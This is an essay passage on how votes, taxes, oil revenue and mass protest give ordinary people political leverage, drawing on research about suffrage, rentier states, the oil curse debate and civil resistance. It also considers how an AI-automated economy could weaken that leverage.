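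Better evidence on cause and effect comes from people who gained the vote at different times. American states gave women the vote in different years between 1869 and 1920, when fewer than a quarter of women had paid jobs. In *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008), the economist Grant Miller compared changes in states that had just adopted women's suffrage with changes in other states. Local spending on public health rose by about 35% within a year or so of women gaining the vote. Child deaths fell by 8–15%, entirely because fewer children died of infectious diseases that better hygiene could prevent. A general advance in medicine would probably have reduced deaths from other causes as well.

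The national gains were less secure. In 1921 Congress created a health program for mothers and infants, partly because its members were nervous about the new women voters. Congress let the program lapse in 1929, after politicians had learned that women did not vote as a bloc.

In the American South, Black citizens gained effective voting rights just as cotton growers stopped needing most of their labor. Machines picked only a small part of the crop in 1950 but nearly all of it by the end of the 1960s. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 banned the literacy tests that seven southern states had used to keep Black people from registering.

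*Valuing the Vote* (2014), by the economists Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington, found that counties with larger Black populations gained more state money after 1965, and that this happened more in states that had used the tests than in southern states that hadn't. The money shifted even though the elected officials were still white. A 10% rise in a county's turnout went with roughly 10% more money from the state. This change followed years of organizing and protest by Black southerners, who did not force it through their importance to cotton growers. The federal government imposed the law on the states, so Black southerners' votes had strong outside protection.

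Brazil in effect extended the franchise by changing its voting equipment. On the old paper ballots, voters had to write a candidate's name or number, and officials threw out many ballots because people with little schooling filled them in wrong. Electronic machines showed the candidate's photograph and guided the voter through each step. In 1998, towns with more than 40,500 registered voters used the machines and smaller ones used paper, so the economist Thomas Fujiwara could compare towns just above and just below that cutoff. He found the machines raised the share of valid votes by about 12 percentage points.

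In *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (2015), Fujiwara estimated the effect on policy by comparing states that adopted the machines at different rates. He found that full adoption raised health care's share of state budgets by an estimated 3.4 percentage points. Among mothers with little education, the share who made more than seven prenatal visits rose by 7 points, and the share of babies born underweight fell by half a point. More educated mothers, whose votes had mostly counted already, saw no such change. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of towns because Brazil has only 27 states, counting the Federal District, but the pattern across mothers is hard to explain in other ways.

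People with little power to stop production can therefore gain a good deal from voting. But the groups that did so all lived in states that still needed most people's work and taxes. A Congress that ignored pensioners would also have angered their working children, and women without paid jobs still raised families and ran the homes that workers relied on.

The studies compare people who have an effective vote with people who don't, in places where elections already decide who governs. They can't show whether elections would still do so if hardly anyone worked. In a fully automated economy, most people would be in the pensioners' position, and the owners of the machines would pay nearly all the taxes. Those owners would be few, but they would have far more reason than today's taxpayers to stop elections from mattering.

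### Who makes a losing government leave

On the day it loses an election, a government still commands the police and the army. In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), Przeworski argued that losers go peacefully when they have a decent chance of winning later and a fight looks worse. Suppose office is worth 100 to a government that has just lost, and it has a 40% chance of returning at the next election. If we ignore the wait, leaving is worth 40. Suppose also that a failed attempt to stay would cost it 50, through prison or exile:

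value of refusing = chance of success × 100 − chance of failure × 50

With a 20% chance of success, refusing to leave is worth −20, so the government leaves. With a 90% chance, refusing is worth 85, so it stays. The government switches from leaving to staying when its chance of success passes 60%. That chance depends heavily on how many other people need to cooperate and whether they do.

Sometimes a few powerful colleagues are enough to stop a leader from overturning a vote. In 1988 Chile's dictator, Augusto Pinochet, held a vote on whether he should rule for another eight years and lost by 56% to 44%. Treisman reports that other members of the junta said he had demanded a state of emergency and they had refused. In Brazil, President Jair Bolsonaro lost the 2022 election and discussed emergency measures with his military chiefs. The heads of the army and air force later testified that they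 had opposed the plan, and in 2025 the Supreme Court sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison.

Courts and officials matter most when they are willing to rule against their own side. After the 2020 American election, judges rejected nearly all of the more than 60 lawsuits that President Trump and his allies brought, and Republican officials in Georgia certified his defeat there. Malawi's constitutional court threw out the president's 2019 re-election because of widespread irregularities, and he lost the rerun. Judges also need other people to protect them and carry out their decisions. In Malawi, soldiers escorted the judges to court to deliver their ruling.

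The people and expectations that make a government accept an election loss vary greatly in how much they depend on large numbers of people. The judgments about automation below are rough.

| What holds the loser to the result | How many people it needs | What automation could change |
|---|---|---|
| Rival politicians and wealthy backers | Dozens to thousands | There may be fewer independent rivals if a few firms own most of the economy |
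| Courts | A few judges, plus people to carry out their rulings | Judges could still rule, but might find nobody to enforce the ruling |
| Election officials | Hundreds of thousands in a large country | Software could check voters and count ballots, leaving fewer people to notice or refuse fraud |
| Armed forces and police | A few commanders, and thousands to obey them | Machines could replace most of the people who might refuse |
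| The expectation of future elections | At least two parties that both expect to win sometimes | Losers could give up hope if the winner could use AI to stay in power for good |

Elections and armed forces both need many people. The United States used about 775,000 poll workers in 2020, and they watched one another as well as the voters. A government that wanted to falsify the result on a large scale would have had to win over or deceive many of them. If software did their work, the government might need to control only the few people who ran it, unless votes were also recorded on paper ballots that anyone could recount. Armies are probably the more serious concern, because an honest count is of little use if the loser has forces that will obey any order.

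Rival elites and judges are few enough that they could, in principle, survive automation. They also have reason to resist a ruler who might take their property or jobs. But the rich can protect themselves from a ruler without protecting anyone else's vote. Britain's Parliament restrained kings long before most British men could vote. Rival elites may therefore preserve elections among themselves while the wider public loses its say.

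A public that wants to defend an election also has to act together. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast argued that citizens can deter a ruler only if they agree on what counts as going too far, because those who resist alone will probably lose. A stolen election can give everyone the same signal on the same day, which slower changes rarely do.

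In 1850, the French parliament took the vote from 2.8 million men without abolishing elections, and the following year the president, Louis-Napoleon, seized full power in a coup. From 1871, the German Empire instead let all men over 25 vote for a parliament that couldn't appoint ministers or discuss foreign policy. A modern government could similarly leave voting rights unchanged but move decisions on taxes, policing or AI to bodies that voters can't remove.

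Slow decline is also hard to stop. In a 2021 study that von Knebel cites, the political scientist Vanessa Boese and her colleagues found that only about a fifth of democracies that had started to become autocratic avoided a complete breakdown. Richer countries were less likely to start becoming autocratic, but their wealth gave them no extra protection once they had. If that pattern holds, the wealth that Boix expects AI to create would help protect democracy mainly before a government begins to weaken elections.

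## Governments that live on oil income and the voters they do not tax

Kuwait and Qatar charge no personal income tax because oil and gas bring in most of what the state spends. Countries like these are the closest existing match to a government funded by the earnings of machines, so they are the main evidence on whether ordinary people can gain or keep a political voice when the state doesn't need their money.

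### What makes a state a rentier

Rents are income from owning a scarce asset, such as an oil field, and producing them takes little work from the population. The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, explain that he defined such states by how much rent foreign people, companies and governments paid them directly. Mahdavy was mostly interested in economic development, but he ended with a short remark about politics. He wrote that a government that can grow without taxing its citizens is independent of them and has money to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents.

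Hazem Beblawi, an Egyptian economist, and Giacomo Luciani, an Italian one, turned this remark into a theory in a book they edited in 1987. In his own chapter, Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, gave the rentier state four features:

1. Rents dominate the economy.
2. The rents come from abroad.
3. Only a few people generate them, while everyone else helps to distribute or spend them.
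4. The government receives most of them.

Oil supplied more than 90% of government revenue in the Arab oil states of the time and added 60–80% to their measured GDP, but only 2–3% of the workforce produced or distributed it. Luciani called these countries allocation states, whose main job is to hand out money, as opposed to production states, which have to raise it at home.

Beblawi thought the second feature was crucial. A landlord's rent comes out of what the tenants produce, so rents from inside a country depend on a productive economy. Money from abroad can support a state whose own economy produces very little else.

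Citizenship in these states became a source of income. In the early 1950s Kuwait's ruler began buying land from prominent families at prices that had little to do with its market value. Most citizens who wanted a government job could get one. Foreigners needed a citizen sponsor to practice a trade, and the sponsor took a share of their earnings. Citizens often did well, but the money was a favor from the ruler, who needed little from them in return.

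### How oil money could weaken the public

Rentier theory offers three reasons why such a government might face less pressure to share power. The best known is low taxation. People who pay taxes want a say in how the government spends them, and a government that doesn't tax people avoids that demand. Low taxes also mean that a refusal to pay does little harm, just as a boycott by households barely hurts a firm that sells mostly to other businesses. If people withhold half their taxes, a government that gets 90% of its revenue from taxes loses 45% of its income, while one that gets 10% from taxes loses 5%.

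Governments can also use oil money to buy support through jobs, subsidies and contracts, and to pay police and soldiers to suppress people whose support they fail to buy. Buying support makes sense only if the recipients could otherwise cause trouble, so citizens of a generous oil state may still have some leverage.

In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, the American political scientist Michael Ross (2015) reviewed the research on these mechanisms and called the cross-country support for the tax and spending arguments "somewhat fragile", partly because oil governments hide or misreport their finances. He also described another explanation, that oil makes office more worth keeping. In the earlier example, a government that had just lost an election had a 40% chance of returning to office later, and would have lost 50 if it tried to stay and failed. With office worth 100, it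 refused to leave only if its chance of success was above 60%. If oil raises the value of office to 300 and nothing else changes, leaving is worth 120 (40% of 300). Refusing is then the better choice even with a 49% chance of success, because it is worth 0.49 × 300 − 0.51 × 50, or 121.5.

### The dispute over oil and democracy

Ross started the statistical debate in 2001 with "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" Using data from 1966 to 1997, he found that countries whose oil exports were large relative to their economies tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income, religion and several other differences. Many later studies had similar results. In his 2015 review, Ross noted that no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960.

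Oil countries may have been different before they had oil. Saudi Arabia was already a monarchy when drillers found oil there in 1938, so comparing it with Portugal may attribute to oil a difference that is much older. Researchers can address this with country fixed effects, which give each country its own baseline. The estimate then relies on changes within countries over time, which removes the influence of anything constant, such as geography or colonial history. Fixed effects can't remove causes that change over time, however. They also make it hard to learn anything from a country that was rich in oil and autocratic throughout the period the data cover.

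Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo applied this method in 2011 to 163 countries, with data going back to 1800. They found no sign that oil made countries less democratic, and in their main analysis more oil was associated with slightly more democracy. They also looked one at a time at 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, and found only eight where democracy seemed to fall as resource income rose.

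Ross and the Norwegian economist Jørgen Andersen then reanalyzed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross 2014). They objected that a country's own history can't show what would have happened to it without oil. If an oil country scores 20 out of 100 for democracy before a boom and 30 afterwards, oil seems to have done no harm. But if similar countries without oil rose from 20 to 60 over the same years, the oil country gained 30 points less than it might have. Something like this happened after the mid-1970s, when both groups became more democratic but the countries without oil moved further.

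Andersen and Ross's larger objection was that Haber and Menaldo assumed oil had the same effect for two centuries. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies also kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Then governments nationalized the industry or forced better terms on the companies. Andersen and Ross cite one estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

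The timing fits this explanation. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democratic more than twice as often as producers, or five times as often if only countries with at least $500 of oil per person count as producers. When Andersen and Ross kept the fixed effects in Haber and Menaldo's model but let the effect of oil change around 1980, oil was associated with less democracy in the later period.

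The size of the effect is less certain. If the change is dated to 1980, about $2,600 more oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. If it is dated to 1984, the same increase lowered the score by 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross also say they can't prove that nationalization was the cause. If they are right, oil did little to free governments from depending on their citizens until those governments controlled the income from it.

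### Missing countries and surviving monarchies

Ranjit Lall, a political scientist, suspected that researchers disagreed partly because they were leaving out different countries. Dictatorships publish fewer statistics than democracies, and most studies dropped a country for any year in which its data had a gap. Lall (2017), in *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate*, instead used multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values based on the rest of the data. Lall then ran the analysis on every version and used the differences between the results to measure the uncertainty that the gaps added.

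The gaps had biased the two sides in opposite directions. Ross's 2001 study had left out many dictatorships with little or no oil, which made oil look more harmful. Haber and Menaldo's had left out 33 oil-producing autocracies, including every major producer that had never become democratic, which made oil look harmless. After Lall filled the gaps, Ross's effect shrank to a fifth of its size in the simplest version of the analysis, and was too uncertain to distinguish from zero once Lall allowed for differences between regions. Haber and Menaldo's small positive effect disappeared, but Andersen and Ross's negative effect after 1980 grew by more than a third.

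Smith and Waldner accept that most published research supports a curse, but they argue that the curse, so far as it exists, is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Small states such as Qatar may owe their independence partly to oil, which gave an outside power a reason to protect them. Without oil, larger neighbors might have absorbed them, and they would not appear in the data as separate autocracies. When Smith and Waldner correct for this survivorship bias, they no longer find a curse.

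Oil producers in other regions have followed different paths since the early 1980s. Those in Latin America have become democratic, most in Africa have made some progress and then stalled, and those in Southeast Asia have split between democracies and lasting dictatorships. Mexico and Indonesia became democratic around the end of the twentieth century. Smith and Waldner suggest that oil may have helped some new democracies survive.

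One explanation for Latin America, which Ross attributes to the political scientist Thad Dunning, is that oil made the rich less afraid of democracy. In very unequal countries, wealthy people fear that poor voters will tax them heavily. A government with oil money can pay for schools and clinics without heavy taxes on the rich. AI would not reduce this fear in the same way if the income that voters wanted to tax belonged to the rich.

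### Three claims about oil

People often use "resource curse" for three claims: that oil helps autocratic governments survive, that it keeps autocracies from becoming democratic, and that it causes democracies to break down. The evidence for them differs considerably. The first can be true without the second, because oil could protect an autocratic government from being replaced by another autocrat without having any particular effect on democracy.

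| Claim | Best evidence | Main reason for doubt | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil helps autocratic governments survive | Many studies find that leaders and regimes with oil last longer, at least since about 1980 | Gulf monarchies may account for much of the pattern | Fairly strong |
| Oil prevents countries from becoming democratic | Oil producers made the change less than half as often as other countries after 1980 | Latin American producers, Mexico and Indonesia became democratic anyway | Moderate for lower odds, poor for "prevents" |
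| Oil destroys established democracies | Lall finds that oil made democracies more likely to fail after 1980 | Other studies find no effect, or find that oil makes democracies more stable | Weak |

Lall suggests that oil may endanger only poor democracies, because its effect was statistically significant in countries with incomes below $5,000 per person and not in richer ones. But his estimates don't show that rich democracies are safe. The estimated effect was about the same size in both groups (0.12 for the poorer countries and 0.13 for the richer), but it was three times as uncertain in the richer group, where democracies have collapsed too rarely to tell whether oil endangers them.

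The third claim matters most to people in today's democracies, and Norway is the usual counterexample. When companies found a large oil field there in 1969, Norway had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Oil has since provided around 30% of government revenue. The state saved much of the money in a fund that was worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian by 2025, and Norwegian elections still decide who governs.

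Norway shows that a democracy can survive large oil revenues. It is weaker evidence on whether votes can survive without economic leverage, because Norway's government has never stopped depending on its people's work and taxes. Norwegians pay high income taxes and a 25% sales tax on most goods, and most adults of working age have jobs. Under its own guideline, the government spends about 3% of its oil fund in a typical year, or roughly $9,000 per person. Norwegian politicians in effect chose to keep depending on taxpayers. A democracy in a fully automated economy could save money in the same way, but it would have few wages left to tax.

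### What happens when a government starts asking for money

An experiment in the Democratic Republic of Congo isolates the effect of taxation better than comparisons between countries, since oil states are unusual in many other ways. In the city of Kananga, the government randomly chose which of 356 neighborhoods to send tax collectors to. Most people there had never paid a formal tax. Weigel, in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, found that the campaign raised the share of owners who paid property tax from 0.1% to 11.6%. It also raised political participation by about 5 percentage points, a 31% increase. Weigel counted people as participating if they went to a town hall meeting or submitted an evaluation of the government, either of which cost the average person about a day's household income.

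Nearly nine in ten owners in the taxed neighborhoods still paid nothing, so being asked to pay may have mattered as much as paying. One limit of the result is that three-quarters of the people at the meetings were men, according to the ICTD, a research center on taxation in poorer countries. The ICTD also points out that a collector at the door is much more visible than a tax hidden in prices, so a hidden tax may do less to make people want a say.

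An experiment with 1,863 villagers in Blora, a district in Indonesia, compared taxes with windfalls more directly. According to Ross, Laura Paler found that villagers monitored officials more closely when the experiment emphasized taxation, but not when it emphasized windfall revenue.

Both experiments support the idea that taxes make people pay attention to government, but they did not test what happens when people who already vote stop paying taxes. A government payment can also give people a reason to participate in politics. The American pensioners described earlier became unusually active because they had a benefit to defend. Still, people who stop paying taxes lose the ability to withhold them in protest.

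Brazil shows how windfalls affect elections that already work. Local governments there receive federal transfers and, in some places, oil royalties, neither of which comes from local taxes. In one study described in Ross's review, a 10% increase in federal transfers was associated with a rise of 10–12 percentage points in the corruption found by random federal audits of towns. Mayors also won re-election more often, and candidates for mayor had less education. Another study in the review found that towns with more oil revenue reported higher spending on public services, but much of the money seemed to go missing.

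The third study found that oil windfalls helped Brazilian mayors stay in power, but only for one election cycle. Voters may have rewarded mayors for new spending at first and later noticed how little they were getting for it. That is moderately encouraging, although mayors have much less power to resist being voted out than national governments do. Brazilian mayors didn't control the auditors, the courts or the election. In all seven local studies Ross reviewed, from five countries, windfalls helped incumbents.

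### The intelligence curse

In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied this research to AI in a series of essays called *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, as workers and taxpayers, and because they can threaten the powerful through votes or revolt. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. If AI did nearly all jobs better and more cheaply, schools would no longer bring in that extra tax. Governments would live on taxes from AI companies and the firms that used their systems, and would have little financial reason to educate people or keep them healthy.

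Drago and Laine also suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on company profits, which was 11.5% in the average rich country in 2022. By their measure, the curse would be taking hold if that share rose toward oil's share in Norway, or the 75% they give for Saudi Arabia. The measure is useful, but Norway's example shows that it tracks where a government's money comes from, not how the government will behave.

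Writers who warn of an "intelligence curse" expect it to be worse than the oil curse. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to invest in other industries and their workers, while AI would keep improving. Oil states also need human officials and soldiers, whom AI might replace. A country that taxed AI heavily to support its citizens could fall behind countries that didn't.

Some of their examples are weaker than their argument. One is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which is extremely poor despite having some $24 trillion in untapped minerals. A government earns nothing from minerals that nobody has mined, and Ross found that oil was the only resource consistently linked to less democracy. Oil states also don't always neglect their people. Beblawi described public services in the Arab oil states as usually adequate and sometimes excellent.

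Drago and Laine take a better comparison, between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource rents of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion in the south, so he had good reason to win people over.

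If that explanation is right, Omanis got clinics because they could still cause trouble, even though the state hardly needed their taxes. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler could take such concessions back, and that AI surveillance and armed drones might end the threat of revolt altogether. Equatorial Guinea would then be a better guide to an automated state than Oman.

### Where AI differs from oil

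Oil money now goes mostly to governments, while AI profits would go to companies first. In this respect an AI economy would look more like the oil industry before the 1970s, a period in which Andersen and Ross found no resource curse. Ross also cites a study of five oil-rich former Soviet countries, which found that oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry. The sample is small, but the finding fits the same pattern.

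Private ownership might not help ordinary people much, however. A government that got most of its revenue from five AI companies would depend on them. The companies could threaten to move abroad unless it lowered their taxes or loosened the rules, and voters would have no comparable threat to make. If the government took the companies over to escape this pressure, it would be much closer to a rentier state.

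AI profits also need not come from abroad. American AI companies sell a great deal to American customers, so much of their income would be internal rent by Beblawi's definition. Internal rent needs a productive economy at home, which would give people leverage if they did the producing. In an automated economy, machines could do it, and the companies could sell mainly to one another and to governments.

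Most of the countries where AI companies are based, with the large exception of China, were democracies long before AI. They resemble Norway when it found oil in 1969 more than Saudi Arabia when it found oil in 1938. A 2019 study that Drago and Laine cite found that countries with fairly high levels of democracy before they discovered oil did not become less democratic afterward. This is probably the best reason for optimism in the oil research. But oil added income to economies that still ran on human work, and AI might replace that work.

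Even the richest oil states have always needed workers. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the jobs and make up nearly nine-tenths of the population, but they can't vote, and the government can deport them. These states are therefore evidence about governments that don't need their *citizens'* labor, which is a weaker condition than not needing anyone's. They have had to manage large numbers of foreign workers who could in principle stop work together, some of whom have gone on strike despite the risk of deportation. A government that used capable robots for this work would not face such strikes.

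Anyone generalizing from the oil states would probably underestimate how independent of its people a government could become and overestimate how quickly an established democracy would decay.

### Taxing AI

Governments will need some new source of revenue if wages shrink. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood give a formula for the most that taxes on labor can raise:

highest labor tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

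Here α is the share of national income that goes to capital, such as machines and buildings, and ε measures how much people cut back on taxed work when the tax rises. If capital gets 40% of income and ε is 0.5, labor taxes can raise at most 46% of GDP. If capital gets 90%, the limit falls below 10%.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose research on a "token tax". Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies count them to bill their customers. Under a 10% tax, a company would owe 10 cents for every $1 of tokens it sold. The companies that rent out computing power would check the count. If they couldn't verify it from outside the model, the government would charge a standard rate based on average use or, as a last resort, inspect the system.

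AI companies can avoid profit taxes by assigning their software and patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. The proposed token tax would apply where the customer is, so companies could not avoid it this way, and it would also raise money for countries that have no AI companies. But it would be hard to collect from people who run a model on their own machines, a problem that Irwin and colleagues leave for future research.

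The tax might also raise less than its supporters hope, because Irwin and colleagues would exempt sales to businesses to avoid discouraging investment. Suppose AI companies sell $1 trillion worth of tokens a year and households buy a fifth of them. A 10% tax would then raise $20 billion, compared with the roughly $5 trillion that the US government collects each year. To replace taxes on wages, a government would need a much broader tax, on profits or on everything people buy.

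A broader tax would still leave the problem that rentier theory identifies, because income from taxing AI is close to a rent. A few companies earn it, and most people contribute nothing that they could withhold. Irwin and colleagues themselves warn that states living on taxes from AI would lose their reason to look after citizens, as they say has happened in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. They overstate the comparison by claiming that most people in those countries live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. They propose passing the tax early, while governments still have a reason to care. That could get the law passed, but it wouldn't give anyone a way to stop a later government from keeping the money.

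Households would pay part of a token tax through higher prices, but this would give them no leverage if the government also supplied their income. A household that received $30,000 from the government and paid back $1,000 in token taxes would have $29,000 to live on. It could refuse to pay only by spending less of the government's money on AI. The tax would also be hidden in prices, and the ICTD suggests that hidden taxes may do little to make people demand a say.

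Giving people a legal right to the income before it reaches the government might work better. In 2004 the economists Nancy Birdsall and Arvind Subramanian proposed writing such a right into Iraq's new constitution, so that a large share of the country's oil revenue would go straight to households. The government could have taxed some of it back, but it would have had to ask openly for money that people regarded as theirs. Iraq's politicians did not adopt the idea, and oil revenue there still goes to the government. For AI, the equivalent would be for citizens to own shares in the AI companies in their own names. A government with loyal enough forces could still seize the shares, but taking them from everyone at once would be harder to do quietly than cutting a benefit.

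## Mass protest and the people ordered to stop it

If a government seized everyone's shares in AI companies, a great many people would probably protest in the streets. Politicians can ignore protesters who don't threaten their chances in an election, and firms can ignore protesters who don't disrupt their operations. A crowd that refuses to go home is harder to ignore, because the government has to give in, wait for people to leave or use force. So far, governments have needed enough people willing to carry out that force.

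### Four ways a crowd can change policy

Marching takes time and sometimes courage, so politicians learn more about how voters feel from a big crowd than from a petition. A protest can also change what people think, often because strangers meet there and go on to organize together. It can stop business, as a general strike or a blockade does. If a crowd stays after the government orders it to leave, soldiers and police have to decide whether to obey orders to remove it.

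| How protest works | What it needs from people | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Showing politicians how voters feel | Votes that could change the result of an election | Elections no longer decide who governs |
| Changing opinion | Neighbors who will listen and organize | The government can do without public support |
| Stopping business | Control over work, purchases or places that others rely on | Machines or other workers keep things running, or police clear the site |
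| Leading soldiers and police to disobey | Human forces with some sympathy for the crowd | Loyal outsiders or machines do the job |

A single uprising can work in several of these ways, which makes it hard to tell which one mattered. In 2000, Yugoslavia's president, Slobodan Milošević, lost an election and refused to accept the result. Coal miners at Kolubara, whose mine fueled about half of Serbia's electricity, went on strike. Hundreds of thousands of people then converged on Belgrade, the police mostly let them through, and Milošević conceded the next day, within two weeks of the election.

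### Rallies that won votes

A large rally may take place where most people already agree with the protesters, so its size doesn't show that it changed anything. To measure the effect of the rally itself, researchers need something that changes turnout but not local opinion, and *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rain.

The Tea Party was an American conservative movement that opposed federal spending and taxes. On April 15, 2009, the day Americans' tax returns were due, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended its rallies in more than 500 places. A study compared places where it rained that day with places that had the same usual chance of rain but stayed dry. Turnout was higher in the dry places, and the movement then grew faster there. An increase in turnout equal to 0.1% of the local population raised the Republican share of the vote in the 2010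 congressional elections by 1.9 percentage points.

An average congressional district had about 710,000 people and cast roughly 200,000 votes that year, so 710 extra protesters were associated with a shift of about 3,800 votes, or around five per protester. Members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large rallies in their districts. When the analysis was repeated as a check with rain on other dates from 1980 to 2008, no date had as large a combined effect.

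The effect of the rallies didn't fade over time. If they had only shown politicians how voters felt, it should have faded as politicians learned the same thing from polls and letters. Madestam and colleagues concluded that the rallies had changed people's views and brought together organizers who kept working until the election. The number of votes per protester is less certain than the overall effect, because rain may also have made the rallies duller for those who came.

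The Tea Party used protest to influence elections, so it didn't need to stop production or win over the police. Unemployed people could do the same as long as elections still decide who governs. They would probably also need a party willing to take up their cause, as the Republicans did for the Tea Party.

### How often nonviolent campaigns win

Protesters who want to bring down a government face a much harder task. The best-known evidence on their chances comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works*, in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often. Chenoweth and Stephan argued that this was because more people, and more kinds of people, will join a peaceful campaign, which makes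 it harder for soldiers, officials and business owners to keep supporting the government.

*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extended the count to 2019. Of the 565 campaigns that had ended by then, 51% of the nonviolent ones and 26% of the violent ones succeeded outright. Success meant that the government fell or the territory became independent within a year of the campaign's peak. Sudan's 2019 uprising met this definition because President Omar al-Bashir fell, but the army took full control again in 2021, and a civil war began in 2023.

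Other researchers have questioned the comparison with violence. Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin (2021), in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, point out that movements with broad support may be more likely to choose nonviolence, so their popularity could explain both why they chose it and why they won. Campaigns are also hard to classify. One critic put Madagascar's 1991–93 uprising in a separate category of "unarmed violence", although newswires reported rock-throwing at only 2% of its 147 events.

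In April 2026, Crabtree and Holbein reanalyzed the book's data in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* They concluded that the book had misreported some results in ways that favored nonviolence, and that nonviolence's advantage disappeared under modest changes to the analysis. They also said that their findings were not evidence that nonviolence backfires. The book's website now has an erratum and corrected tables from the same month. In August, Chenoweth and Stephan replied with a working paper, listed on Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page, and called the evidence "surprisingly strong" in its title.

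For people whose work nobody needs, why some peaceful campaigns win and others lose matters more than how peaceful campaigns compare with violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded more than 40% of the time from the 1960s until about 2010, and as much as 65% of the time in the 1990s, but fewer than 34% have succeeded since 2010. The Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth leads at Harvard's Ash Center, reports that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010. The two figures cover different sets of movements, so they don't show a further fall.

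Chenoweth thinks the main cause is a change in the campaigns. The average campaign involved 2.7% of the population at its peak in the 1990s, but only 1.3% after 2010. Organizers can now use social media to fill a square without first building the groups that could run a long strike, and social media also makes organizers easier to monitor. More than half of the campaigns of the 2010s had a violent fringe, compared with about a third of earlier campaigns.

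Governments have also become better at suppressing protest, but Chenoweth finds less support for that as the main explanation. Suppression and smaller crowds are hard to separate as causes, since good surveillance and early arrests would also make crowds smaller. Another factor is that activists started 96 nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s, compared with 60 in the decade before, and some of the extra ones may never have had much chance of success.

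### When soldiers and police refuse

Cebul (2025), in *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion*, writes that defection by the security forces is often what finally brings down a violent ruler. In October 2025 an army unit in Madagascar announced that it would not shoot at young people protesting against water and power cuts, and joined them in the capital. The president fled, and within days the unit's colonel had taken power. Madagascar's protests were part of a wave of youth protests that year. *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* describes outcomes ranging from toppled governments to violent crackdowns.

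Soldiers can also defect by carrying out their orders slowly. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Citizens gathered outside, many of the soldiers did as little as possible, and one commander later testified that he hadn't carried out an order to drag lawmakers out. The lawmakers voted to end martial law within hours, and after more protests they impeached Yoon.

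Soldiers may refuse to stop a protest because they agree with the protesters, have relatives in the crowd, worry that a court will punish them later, or think the ruler is about to lose. The last reason makes the statistics on defection hard to interpret. If officers change sides once a government is already falling, defection will correlate with the protesters' success even where it did little to cause it.

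Governments can work around reluctant troops. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, the general commanding one of the Chinese army's best units, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The government court-martialed him and brought in troops from several regions, much as an employer brings in replacements from another town during a strike. In June the troops shot their way into the city.

Armies also train people to overcome their reluctance. Onken and colleagues cite a claim that only a quarter of American front-line soldiers fired their rifles at the Germans in the Second World War, and that new training had raised the share to 90% by the Vietnam War. Historians seriously doubt the first figure, but modern armies do train soldiers to shoot without hesitating.

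Most governments can find someone to shoot at protesters. According to Peace Science Digest, 92% of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 faced some lethal violence, up from 80% between 1900 and 2006. Mass killings were much rarer, occurring during 23% of nonviolent campaigns between 1955 and 2013, compared with 68% of violent ones. Governments' reliance on human forces has therefore limited mass killings of nonviolent protesters, but it usually hasn't prevented lethal violence altogether.

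### What trade unions add

Boycotts and strikes often weaken a regime more than even the largest demonstrations do, according to Harvard Magazine's account of Chenoweth's research, *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025). If they do so by costing the regime money, protest will lose much of its force when machines do the work.

The political scientist Charles Butcher and his co-authors came closest to testing this in *Striking it Free?* (2017), using new data on which nonviolent campaigns included national trade unions. Campaigns with unions were more likely to win major concessions in the short term and less likely to fail, and their countries were more likely to become democratic afterward. The researchers had expected unions to help because the state partly depends on their members, which gives a campaign leverage. Unions also have local branches linked nationally, so a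 campaign can survive the arrest of its leaders.

The results suggest that organization accounts for a good part of unions' effect. Larger campaigns were more likely to succeed, but size had no clear link to avoiding failure or to later democracy, while union participation was linked to both. If unions helped only by adding people or causing disruption, size should have had a stronger link to those two outcomes. Still, strong unions usually have both leverage and organization, so the study can't show what a union would achieve with only one of them.

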